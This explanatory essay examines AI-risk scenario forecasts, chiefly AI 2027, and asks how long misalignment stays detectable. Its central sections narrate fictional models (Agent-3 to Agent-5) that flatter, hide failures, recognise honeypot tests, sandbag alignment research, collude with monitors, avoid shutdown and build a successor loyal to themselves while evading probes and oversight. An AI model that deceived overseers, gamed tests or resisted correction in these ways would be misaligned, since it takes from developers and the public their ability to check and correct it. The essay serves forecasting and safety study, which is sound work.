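# Scenario forecasts of how AI misalignment goes from being caught to going unnoticed

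## What these scenarios are and what counts as being caught

A scenario forecast is a story about the future that moves forward in dated steps. The writer describes the coming year in detail, takes that description as given, asks what would happen next, and repeats this until the story ends. Since the early 2020s, researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have used scenario forecasts to work out how its development might go, and several share a plot. An AI company builds a series of increasingly capable models. The early models misbehave in ways that people notice and correct. The later ones still have goals their makers never intended, but by then nobody can establish this, and the company depends on them for much of its work.

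The best known of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Others differ from it on how long misalignment stays noticeable and what ends that stage. These differences affect how much chance people get to learn from failures they can still see.

### How the writers work

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) was a forerunner of *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk at the time, tried to write the most plausible history he could of the years 2022 to 2026. He wrote 2022 first, then wrote 2023 as if his account of 2022 had come true, and so on. He argued that most storytellers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. He also thought that most serious discussion of AI was too abstract, and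 that writing out a concrete case sometimes shows the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed.

*What 2026 looks like* already contains a short version of this progression from misalignment that is caught to misalignment that goes unnoticed. For 2024, Kokotajlo imagined AIs that sometimes pursue the wrong goal, but so blatantly that people fix it at once. For example, a chatbot trained to prolong conversations starts stalling, and the company adjusts the reward. For 2025, he imagined researchers setting up honeypots, situations in which a model can seemingly profit from treachery. Some models press a button marked "kill all humans". Hardly anyone is shocked, because other contrived situations produce the opposite behaviour, and people can find evidence for almost any conclusion. By 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, often about what the chatbots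 want, and if anyone knows the true answer, they cannot convince others. The essay ends there. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had found this part difficult and confusing to write.

He told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that events had followed the essay more closely than he expected. He foresaw models that reason by writing notes to themselves and the fight between the US and China over chips. He overestimated how fast new chip factories would open, and the flood of AI propaganda he feared mostly did not appear. The honeypot passage proved accurate. Collier pointed out that researchers set up such tests in 2025 and that people argued about what the results meant.

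Kokotajlo went on to work at OpenAI, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the missing sequel. He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They drafted it period by period until they reached an ending, scrapped that draft, and started again. They then wrote a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, which took several more attempts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. More than 100 people commented on drafts.

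The writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of role-playing game. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting from the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can do the work of its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. In some runs the resulting AI follows human intentions, and in others it is misaligned. Designers can learn something about how officials and executives behave under pressure from a game like this, but they can't learn what goals a real training process would produce.

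*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a later essay from the AI Futures Project, adds a second question to "what happens next?", which is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each company and government has already taken the actions that best serve its interests. This is a demanding test for stories about detection, because a writer who has a company switch off its best model on thin evidence must explain why the company would give up its lead.

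Through 2026, the forecast in *AI 2027* relies on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. *AI 2027* says its forecast is much less grounded after that, which is a weakness because the models whose misalignment nobody can prove all appear in the later part.

### Why a developer cannot read off a model's goals

A language model is a neural network, essentially an enormous collection of numbers that turn a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. In the first stage of training, a program shows the network some text, compares the network's guess with the word that followed, and adjusts the numbers to make the guess slightly better. After a vast number of repetitions, the network holds a great deal of knowledge and can imitate almost any kind of author.

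The developer then trains the model to answer instructions as a helpful assistant would, following a document, often called a spec, that sets out how the model should behave. In a third phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

The developer rewards behaviour rather than writing a goal into the network, and a model can behave the same way for different reasons. Suppose one model is always honest and another is honest only where the grader can check. Both give the same answers and earn the same scores on every task the grader can check, so training on those scores doesn't favour the always-honest model. On the remaining tasks, a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth, or better. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says that a company can write a spec and train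 a model on it, "but they can't check to see whether or not it worked".

Developers can partly see inside a model. They can train a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity for signs of a given kind of thought, such as deception. They can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. How much this reveals depends on how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model is computing. The AI Futures Project concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its scenario would have to be "importantly different and more optimistic".

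Misalignment means that a model's goals or principles differ from those its developer tried to instil. A model can be misaligned without malice or awareness, for example if it has learned to make its results look impressive and has never recognized that this departs from its instructions. Misalignment becomes adversarial when the model knows that its goals differ from its developer's and works against the developer to pursue them. Scheming is covert adversarial misalignment, in which the model pursues its own goals while appearing to comply.

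People who report scheming do not always mean all of this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of the research, breaks the claim into parts: the system has goals that diverge from what humans want, it tends to pursue them on its own, and it knows that they diverge and hides the fact. An experiment can support one part without supporting the others. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for incidents outside the laboratory, keeps "scheming" for covert misalignment and uses "scheming-related" for behaviour that resembles it or might lead up to it. Even so, its examples of scheming include coding agents that got round a safeguard against deleting files. The agents may have been scheming, or they may have been using a bad method to finish the user's task, with no goal of their own to hide.

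### Red flags, decisive evidence and action

Calling a model's misalignment "detectable" can refer to any of three events, which may be far apart in time. The first is a red flag, a sign of misalignment that also has an innocent explanation. The evidence may then become decisive, meaning that the developer's leadership can no longer explain it away. Finally, someone may act by withdrawing the model, retraining it or telling the government.

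An invented case shows how the first can happen alone. A company uses its newest model to review security changes in its own software. Over a month, a deception probe flags 30 of 9,000 reviews. Engineers find that 22 of the 30 concern fraud-detection code, and reading about fraud is known to set off the probe. They can't explain the other eight. They retrain the model on similar reviews, and the probe stops flagging them. That would happen whether the retraining fixed a problem or only taught the model to think in a way the probe misses. With a competitor about to release a rival product, the engineers file a note and the company keeps using the model for reviews.

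Sensible people might accept the same observations and still never agree on whether a model is scheming, because they disagree about whether the false alarms are independent. Suppose managers start with a one-in-ten suspicion, and an alarm is three times as likely to sound if the model is scheming as if it is not. One alarm moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. If alarms of different types have independent errors, a second raises the probability to 50 per cent and a third to 75. But if they all respond to the same innocent cause, the later alarms add almost nothing and the probability stays near 25 per cent. In *AI 2027*, the safety staff and the sceptics have roughly this disagreement over a model that shows several anomalies at once, and the company does not pause.

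On this definition, whether evidence is decisive depends on who receives it. Leaders with a narrow lead over a rival have more reason to keep looking for innocent explanations than leaders with time to spare. A cautious company could withdraw a model over a red flag without waiting for proof, and a reckless one could keep running a model it knew was misaligned.

### The detection window

The detection window is the time between the first misbehaviour that overseers catch and the first misaligned model whose misalignment they cannot establish. Alarms may still go off after the window closes, but overseers can no longer determine what they mean.

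While the window is open, developers can reproduce a real failure, work out which part of training caused it, change that part, and see whether the next model fails in the same way. If each round takes three months, a three-year window allows twelve rounds, but a four-month window allows only one. Outsiders also need time, since a legislature has to hear of a failure and believe the report before it can respond. After the window closes, researchers can still theorise and build deliberately misaligned models to practise on, but they no longer have a confirmed failure in the model they are worried about.

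The window for catching misalignment is harder to use than this suggests, partly because correcting a failure may help close it. Training against the lies that overseers catch can produce a more honest model or one that lies better. Nobody gets a signal when the window closes, either, because a year without incidents would be expected both from aligned models and from models that have become too good at concealment.

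There is fairly good reason to think that the window in which misalignment is caught has opened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists blackmail and attempted self-preservation among the behaviours that researchers have recorded in controlled experiments. It also describes two problems with testing that bear on when the window might close: models now often recognise when someone is testing them, and evaluation developers count reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, among their leading concerns.

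### What each story is for

How long the window lasts in a given story depends partly on why somebody wrote it.

A forecast in the strict sense attaches a probability to an event and a date, so anyone can score it afterwards. A most-likely-case story combines many such guesses, so the whole story is much less likely than any one of them. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10). It may still be more likely than any other equally detailed story.

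*AI 2027* is of this type. Its writers chose 2027 because it was their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of AI that matches humans generally. Their medians, the dates by which they thought this as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The length of the window depends more on how quickly AI improves once it begins to speed up its own development than on the early date. For that pace, the story roughly follows its writers' median guess, though they also considered a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible.

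The writer of a worst-case story picks the bad branches on purpose, to see whether a plan survives them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends using AI forecasts in a similar way, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is likely. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five futures, ranging from a slowdown to a "Take-Off" in which misaligned systems pose severe risks, and gives no likelihood for any of them. A short window in a stress-test story is a condition of the test, so it can't be read as an estimate.

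Recommendations have the opposite bias. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is in the group's words "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. People in the story have years to study their models because the group thinks they should have that time.

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* does not quite fit any of these descriptions. It starts from the same crisis as the other ending, and the AI Futures Project wrote it as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. The project warned readers that it did not endorse many of the choices people make in this ending.

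## AI 2027: from Agent-1 to Agent-4

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, through four generations of models between late 2025 and September 2027. OpenBrain uses each model mainly to speed up research on the next, so the models do more and more of the work of building and checking their successors.

AI 2027 tells readers things about these models that OpenBrain's staff can only guess at. For Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4, the AI Futures Project gives its own verdict on how aligned each model is, so readers can compare it with what the staff notice.

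| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Alignment, according to the writers | What overseers notice | What they cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Strong programmer and research assistant that needs close management | No separate verdict, but often sycophantic | Flattery, and lies in a few rigged demonstrations | Whether its honesty extends beyond what graders can check |
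| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as the best human research engineers | Mostly aligned, somewhat sycophantic | It might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped | Whether it would want to |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Misaligned but not adversarial | Flattery, hidden failures and massaged statistics, all becoming rarer | Whether it has become more honest or better at lying |
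| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Adversarially misaligned | Several anomalies that together suggest sabotage | Whether the anomalies are false alarms |

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. A superhuman coder does any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard on all the mental work of AI research. AI 2027 treats alignment as a matter of degree. It calls Agent-2 "mostly aligned", but also describes all of Agent-4's predecessors as misaligned, in the sense that none had absorbed the spec in the right way.

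### Failures that people can still see

Agent-1 knows a lot and writes code quickly, but it struggles with long tasks. Its spec combines a few broad goals, such as helping the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific rules. OpenBrain's safety researchers wonder whether the model stays honest when nobody checks. They can't tell by inspecting the network, so they look for behaviour that departs from the spec.

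In *AI 2027*, researchers find that Agent-1 often flatters them and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task in order to get a better rating. *AI 2027* predicted that ordinary use in 2025 would bring nothing as extreme as the incidents of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) names one possible miss, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The project was unsure whether this counted, because the prediction covered only outbursts that users had not encouraged, and users had partly encouraged this one.

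Much of the Agent-1 chapter described things that already existed. AI 2027's self-assessment called the chapter's account of how companies train a model on a spec an easy prediction, since it was already true at publication. The chapter's accuracy therefore lends little support to the chapters on Agent-3 and Agent-4.

OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, updating it every day on data produced by the previous day's version. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped from the company and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The test doesn't measure whether the model would want to do any of this. OpenBrain cites the danger as a reason not to release Agent-2 to the public. China steals it in February anyway, and the closer race makes it harder to pause later.

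### How training for success wears down honesty

AI 2027 also gives a best guess about what is happening inside the models, and says that the field has no consensus on this.

After its first stage of training, the network has no fixed character, though it understands concepts such as honesty fairly well. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and in the story it settles into that single character. Because the character is an AI made by OpenBrain, the network also learns what it is and what situation it is in.

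The trouble starts when OpenBrain trains this assistant to succeed at long tasks on its own. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines the company spending about 95 per cent of its research effort and experimental computing power on making its models better at their tasks, and only a little on alignment. When a small dishonesty raises the score and the grader misses it, training makes that dishonesty slightly more likely.

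This can make a model dishonest without the model realizing it. Its definition of "honest" can broaden until it no longer counts convenient phrasing, or claims it isn't sure about, as lies. Its priorities can also shift until it thinks that a helpful, harmless and honest assistant may lie when a task requires it. AI 2027 calls these changes distortion. Such a model may sincerely believe that it follows its spec, so a probe that looks for deliberate deception might find nothing.

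AI 2027 also describes a deeper change, which it calls subversion. At first, Agent-3 gathers information, acquires resources and impresses people because these things help it to be a good assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose each time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning. The model then pursues information and resources for their own sake. Researchers call such goals instrumentally convergent because they are useful for achieving almost any other goal.

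In Kokotajlo's example of this pressure, the spec tells the model to act in the best interests of humanity, and in the middle of a coding task the model starts to wonder whether humanity would be better off if OpenBrain slowed down. It gets less done while it wonders, so training will tend to favour a model that finds the company's account of its mission convincing. Kokotajlo thinks training would still reward this convenient conclusion if OpenBrain left such episodes out of the training data instead of penalising them. He compares this to people who disapprove of the military until a defence contractor offers them a well-paid job.

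Making models more intelligent doesn't fix this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Scott Alexander agreed that models were becoming more reliable as they got better at understanding what their trainers wanted. But some failures come from people training a model to do the wrong thing. If raters reward answers for citing sources but never look the sources up, they train the model to invent sources, and a more intelligent model would still be rewarded for inventing them.

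Alexander expected this kind of failure to get much worse as companies trained agents, because cheating is often a quick way to succeed. He imagined a developer that rewards success most of the time and trains against lying and cheating in a tenth or a hundredth of cases. This could produce a model like a startup founder who loves winning and follows regulations only to stay out of jail.

For the mechanism to work, honesty and success must conflict fairly often during training, and graders must miss many of the conflicts. Kokotajlo lists reasons why this might not happen. The grading may be accurate enough that obeying the spec almost never conflicts with earning a high score, or the conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training. He also suspects that a model's goals change much more in the first tenth of this training than in the rest. If so, a model that is still mostly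 honest after the first tenth might stay that way.

### Fewer lies or better lies

OpenBrain finishes Agent-3 in March 2027, and in April the safety team tries to align it. The researchers can't set its goals directly. They disagree about whether it is trying to follow instructions, earn reward or do something else, and the evidence is inconclusive. When they notice bad behaviour, they patch it without knowing whether they have fixed the cause or only one symptom.

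Honesty is the clearest case of misalignment that may go unnoticed. Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter users and covers up evidence of failure, as earlier models did, but more skilfully. It sometimes uses the statistical tricks that human scientists use to make dull results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes makes up data. As the training goes on, the researchers record fewer of these incidents. The AI Futures Project points out that this could be because the model is lying less or because it is lying more skilfully.

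Reviewers may catch fewer lies because Agent-3 lies less or because it hides its lies better. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports are dishonest before training and reviewers catch 60 of them. After training, they catch 15. If they still catch 60 per cent of the lies, training has cut the total to 25. If the lies are now subtler and reviewers catch only 15 per cent, there are still 100. The reviewers can't tell which has happened unless they know what share of the lies they catch, and they can't work that out from the number caught. Someone could plant false reports and count how many the reviewers find, but these would be lies that a human or a weaker model knows how to write, and Agent-3's may be harder to catch.

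Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning problems, where researchers can easily spot dishonest answers and train against them. Elsewhere it says what people want to hear. On politics, it repeats the middle position of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user thinks otherwise, in which case it agrees with the user. When staff ask about the race to build more powerful AI, it replies that there are serious theoretical concerns but that current methods seem to be working well. OpenBrain therefore learns very little about Agent-3's faults by asking it.

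The company plans to align Agent-3, verify that this has worked, then use Agent-3 to align the next model. The first step partly succeeds. The second is inconclusive because three explanations fit Agent-3's behaviour: it has absorbed the spec properly, it has goals that would show only in new circumstances, or it is plotting against the company and biding its time. Most of the few people who know about the model choose the first explanation, since nobody has specific evidence for the others. Kokotajlo writes in the forecast that the people in charge want to believe the model is safe and will be satisfied unless they see conclusive evidence that it isn't. They go ahead and use Agent-3 to align the next model.

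In AI 2027, Agent-3 is misaligned, but in April nobody can show it. In August, OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are thoroughly tested and fully obedient. By then, the hallucinations and jailbreaks of earlier models, which might have made him doubt this, have largely disappeared. The safety team doesn't circulate a memo about misalignment until September, and that memo is about Agent-4.

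The line between Agent-3 and a schemer is less sharp than AI 2027's labels suggest. AI 2027 says that Agent-3 isn't introspective enough to understand how far it has drifted from the spec, and that it mostly stays out of trouble and does its work. But it also says that Agent-3 is arguably "playing the training game", meaning it makes its behaviour look good to the researchers while knowingly ignoring what they want whenever complying would reduce its reward. A model that does this on purpose is already hiding something. AI 2027 compares it with a teenager who has learned to nod through lectures on morality without changing their opinions much, which suggests that more alignment training may not change the model's goals.

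### Why the overseers see less each time

The biggest loss comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain changes how its models think. A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, today's reasoning models can perform at most about 500 operations in sequence during one pass. To reason for longer, a model has to write something down and read it back, which gives humans a chain of thought to read too.

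In AI 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 feed its internal vectors back into its own early layers instead of turning every thought into words. AI 2027 calls the result neuralese. These vectors can carry much more information than text. If a model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token can carry up to log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. The model's internal vectors each contain several thousand numbers. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token, though the model might not use all of that capacity.

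In AI 2027, Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors. Copies of the model can store these in a shared database for other copies to read, so humans can no longer follow much of what the copies think or tell each other. The researchers can ask Agent-3 to translate, which means trusting the model they are trying to check, or they can study the vectors with tools that aren't good enough.

The plot depends heavily on the switch from readable reasoning to neuralese. AI 2027 acknowledges that misalignment would be much easier to notice if models' reasoning stayed readable and mostly faithful. A model that had to plan sabotage in words would leave a record of its reasons, so OpenBrain would not have to infer them from odd test results. At the time of writing, AI 2027 reported no known case of a leading company putting neuralese into its best models. It guesses that neuralese made training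 too inefficient, because a model that thinks in text can learn from every word of a known sentence at once, while one that uses neuralese has to process the words one at a time. It expects the trade-off to look much better by April 2027.

The writers also named other developments that could have the same effect. Companies might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to follow. They might also train the written reasoning to look nice, which would teach models to pass messages that seem harmless to a monitor. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Alexander on his podcast, mentioned an OpenAI result in which models sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they were going to cheat. When researchers trained them not to write this, they kept cheating without saying so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, asks developers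 to consider how their design decisions affect readable reasoning, because such reasoning may be fragile. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* also describes readable reasoning as valuable for overseeing current models, and warns that some architectural changes could greatly reduce its value.

Supervision also weakens because the supervisors are less capable than the models they watch. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so copies of Agent-2 do most of the monitoring. They can give Agent-3 a problem, wipe its memory and pose the same problem in different words, or show it a plan first as OpenBrain's own work and then as a competitor's. If the answers differ, they alert a human. These tests don't catch a model that gives the same false answer every time.

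When Agent-4 arrives, Agent-3 takes over much of the supervision. It can't read Agent-4's neuralese any better than humans can read Agent-3's, and Agent-4 has a good idea of how to impress it. Agent-3's own reports are also unreliable, because it puts pleasing its overseers ahead of informing them accurately. Copies of Agent-3 make some attempt to align Agent-4 with the spec, but they fail for much the same reasons that OpenBrain's staff failed with Agent-3. The copies can't reliably tell success from failure, and nobody in charge wants to give up much performance for safety.

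The tests get less informative too. OpenBrain sets up honeypots, for instance by telling Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave. The company has removed specific mentions of honeypots from the training data, but the models are clever enough to guess that it uses them. Agent-4's tests are consistently shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it can recognize them and behaves well in them. Realistic tests would need to look like large, long projects with thousands of copies of Agent-4 at work, which would be expensive to fake.

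### Agent-4 and the evidence of September 2027

A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them. Training has left it with a mixture of drives, which AI 2027 sums up as continuing its research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since that happens routinely in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself for roughly the same reasons human organisations do. Agent-4 understands that OpenBrain wants something different, and it is willing to deceive the company.

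Agent-4 still does what OpenBrain asks most of the time, because people would notice a drop in useful work and train that behavior away. It holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve alignment, and on capabilities research that would lead to its replacement. It intends to design the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 while appearing to follow the spec.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from the company. Lifland explained why in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview released in August 2026, some months after it was recorded. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs it had left, and people might discover it and unite against it. If it stays, it can win influence over the company and later over the government. Lifland conceded that escape makes more sense for a model that can't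 align its successor and expects OpenBrain to replace it. Because Agent-4 stays, the safety team has no escape or attack to point to and has to work from small irregularities in the behaviour of a model that does its job very well.

OpenBrain notices them anyway. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, but not on most other tasks. Noise normally makes a system worse, but if a model is using part of its ability to sabotage its own work, noise can disrupt the sabotage more than the work. The innocent explanation is that AI systems have many unexplained quirks, and some prompts improve results for no known reason.

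The probes also raise alarms, which suggest that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover quite a lot. A model that does safety research has good reason to think about these topics, but some of the alarms come during unrelated tasks. The sceptics respond to these by pointing out that the probes are known to give false positives. As far as anyone at OpenBrain can tell, all the alarms could be false.

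The safety team's clearest result comes from models it deliberately made adversarial to practise on. Their misalignment survives training, and the team's methods can't reliably detect it. Agent-4's good test results are therefore very weak evidence that it is aligned, because a scheming model would have got them too, but this doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

In their memo, the concerned researchers argue that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably catch or remove scheming, and that two different kinds of warning sign suggest it is happening. It is hard to think of one innocent cause for both signs, since one concerns the model's performance and the other its internal workings. The sceptics can still explain each sign separately. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centres. But Agent-4 already runs the company's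 cybersecurity, and it is much smarter than the monitors that check its code.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to build a model that is easier to understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and their Chinese rival is two months behind. The memo leaks to the press, and in October the decision passes to a committee of company and government representatives.

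The first competent schemer in *AI 2027* attracts suspicion in the same month it appears. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel objected that a conspiracy among so many copies should fail, because some isolated copy would have to invent a story and would reveal the conspiracy. Kokotajlo replied that this is what happens in the scenario. He expected warning signs like these, and described the evidence against the AIs as concerning but "not by itself a smoking gun".

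Alexander thought that people would keep explaining such signs away. Ten years earlier, he said, people might have named an AI that lies as proof that misalignment was a serious problem. Now AIs lie all the time, he said, but everyone understands how training produces the lies and nobody is alarmed, including him. He expected companies to keep training away one odd failure after another until none remained that worried anyone.

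### How unsure the writers are about the goals

*AI 2027* gives Agent-4 one set of goals because a story needs one. In the forecast, Kokotajlo sorts the possible goals of a model like Agent-3 into six groups and allows for mixtures of them. The three main writers then each estimated how likely each possibility was to be a prominent part of the truth. Each writer's estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent because several possibilities can be true together.

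| What drives the model | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or are useful for almost any aim | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| One goal in some situations and another elsewhere | 80% | 90% | 80% |
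| Several goals balanced against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

These are large disagreements between coauthors. Kokotajlo considers it ten times as likely as Larsen does that the model's goal is reward itself. He describes an experiment that shows why it is so hard to predict a model's goal. Researchers trained a tiny network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it and headed for the corner. Both goals had scored about the same in training, and nobody has a good theory of which one a network will learn when that happens.

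Some goals are easier to expose than others. Kokotajlo argues that if a model's overriding goal is reward, a good safety team should be able to tell by offering it a large reward for something that obviously breaks the spec. A model whose goals are knowledge and influence has less reason to accept such an offer.

All three writers thought it at least 80 per cent likely that the model would have different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo's example is a model that obeys the spec where it is explicit and otherwise does whatever earns reward. Such a model would pass any test that gave it a chance to violate the spec flagrantly, and would misbehave only in grey areas where people disagree about what counts as misbehaviour.

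In the 2026 interview, Lifland told AXRP that the story's specific outcome, in which the AI comes to value instrumentally convergent goals for their own sake, had "maybe 10% or 20%" probability, though he was recalling the figure from memory. The table's figure is higher, at 50 to 80 per cent, because it covers any outcome in which such goals, or other stand-ins for reward, feature prominently. He said that any specific prediction about an AI's goals would be unlikely to come true, but that he and his colleagues had forced themselves to make one.

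Lifland also described how the team chose the order of events. At a whiteboard, they worked out what goals the AI had at each point in the story. They settled on a model that first flatters people without much awareness of doing so, then develops unwanted drives that its developers notice but fail to train out completely, and finally thinks about how to deceive them. Lifland said the AI ends up misaligned probably just because that was the team's median view when they started. He himself was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

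The writers had built a numerical model of the speed of AI progress but had nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland had considered a step-by-step simulation in which the AI's goals change, tests sometimes catch a problem, and the developers respond. He doubted it would be useful until somebody had a good way to estimate how likely the AI is to be misaligned at each step and how much each response changes that likelihood.

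## The two endings of AI 2027

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of the model for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Foreign governments call for a pause, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House already worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, backs off when employees protest, and settles for an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

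The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They can't prove that the model is misaligned, so they point to the stakes. Years of progress are happening in weeks, and the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is two months behind. They say America could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both far-fetched. The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

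*AI 2027* splits into two endings at this point. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. The members have the same evidence in both endings, and two changed votes would turn one result into the other. The AI Futures Project based the race ending on what it found most plausible.

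### How the warning signs disappear

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the spec, retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and finds that the warning signs have gone. As with Agent-3's honesty training, the problem may be gone or the tests may have stopped detecting it. To tell which, OpenBrain would need a measurement it had not used to judge the fixes. In the story the fixes fail, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously so that the people who are worried get no new evidence.

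Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5, so it faces the alignment problem that OpenBrain failed to solve. It knows little about how an AI's goals form and has only a few makeshift ways of changing them, but its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed. Its own preferences are tangled, and it can't easily tell which of them are its real goals. It postpones most of that question and builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, by gathering power and removing threats, so that Agent-4 can decide later what else it wants.

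OpenBrain's weaker models read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it, and flag some of its lies. When the staff ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team becomes more suspicious and writes urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring many others.

Agent-4 is obscuring its research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. It starts with tiny networks, finds which methods still work on larger ones, and eventually applies them to itself. Ordinary training makes many small adjustments and can get stuck with a clumsy solution, as evolution did with the human eye. An AI that understands its own workings can replace the clumsy parts. In November 2027 Agent-4 creates Agent-5 by rewriting much of its own network as long but orderly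 code. Agent-4 keeps its discoveries to itself because humans could have used them to inspect and correct its goals.

OpenBrain debates the risks and then deploys 400,000 copies of Agent-5 inside the company. Agents 2, 3 and 4 all monitor the new model, but Agents 2 and 3 are far too weak to understand it, Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

### Why quiet months raise trust

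Agent-5 can read OpenBrain's internal messages and email, and it is better at office politics than any group of people. It makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop the project, and it produces evidence that supports giving it more freedom. According to the AI Futures Project, even an AI with the political skills of a typical corporate lobbyist could do this. The committee decided in October that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

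The committee's growing confidence is reasonable except that it assumes too high a rate of visible incidents from a misaligned model. To use invented numbers, suppose a member puts the chance that the model is misaligned at 40 per cent, and expects a misaligned model to cause a visible incident in three months out of ten and an aligned one to cause none. After three quiet months the member should lower the estimate to about 19 per cent, and after six to about 7 per cent. That incident rate might suit an earlier, clumsier model, but Agent-5 can foresee what would alarm the committee and avoid it. A quiet month is therefore about as likely whether or not Agent-5 is misaligned, and after six of them the estimate should still be about 40 per cent.

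As months pass without visible trouble, the people who predicted it also lose credibility. By December a few people are warning that Agent-5 is gathering power, but they have only circumstantial evidence, such as advice in which it seems to play down arguments against its own interests. The public remembers earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true in the story, and groups the new warning with them. By mid-2028 people who work on AI safety are the butt of jokes. Some admit they were wrong, while the rest have no new evidence, so they repeat their old arguments and sound like conspiracy theorists.

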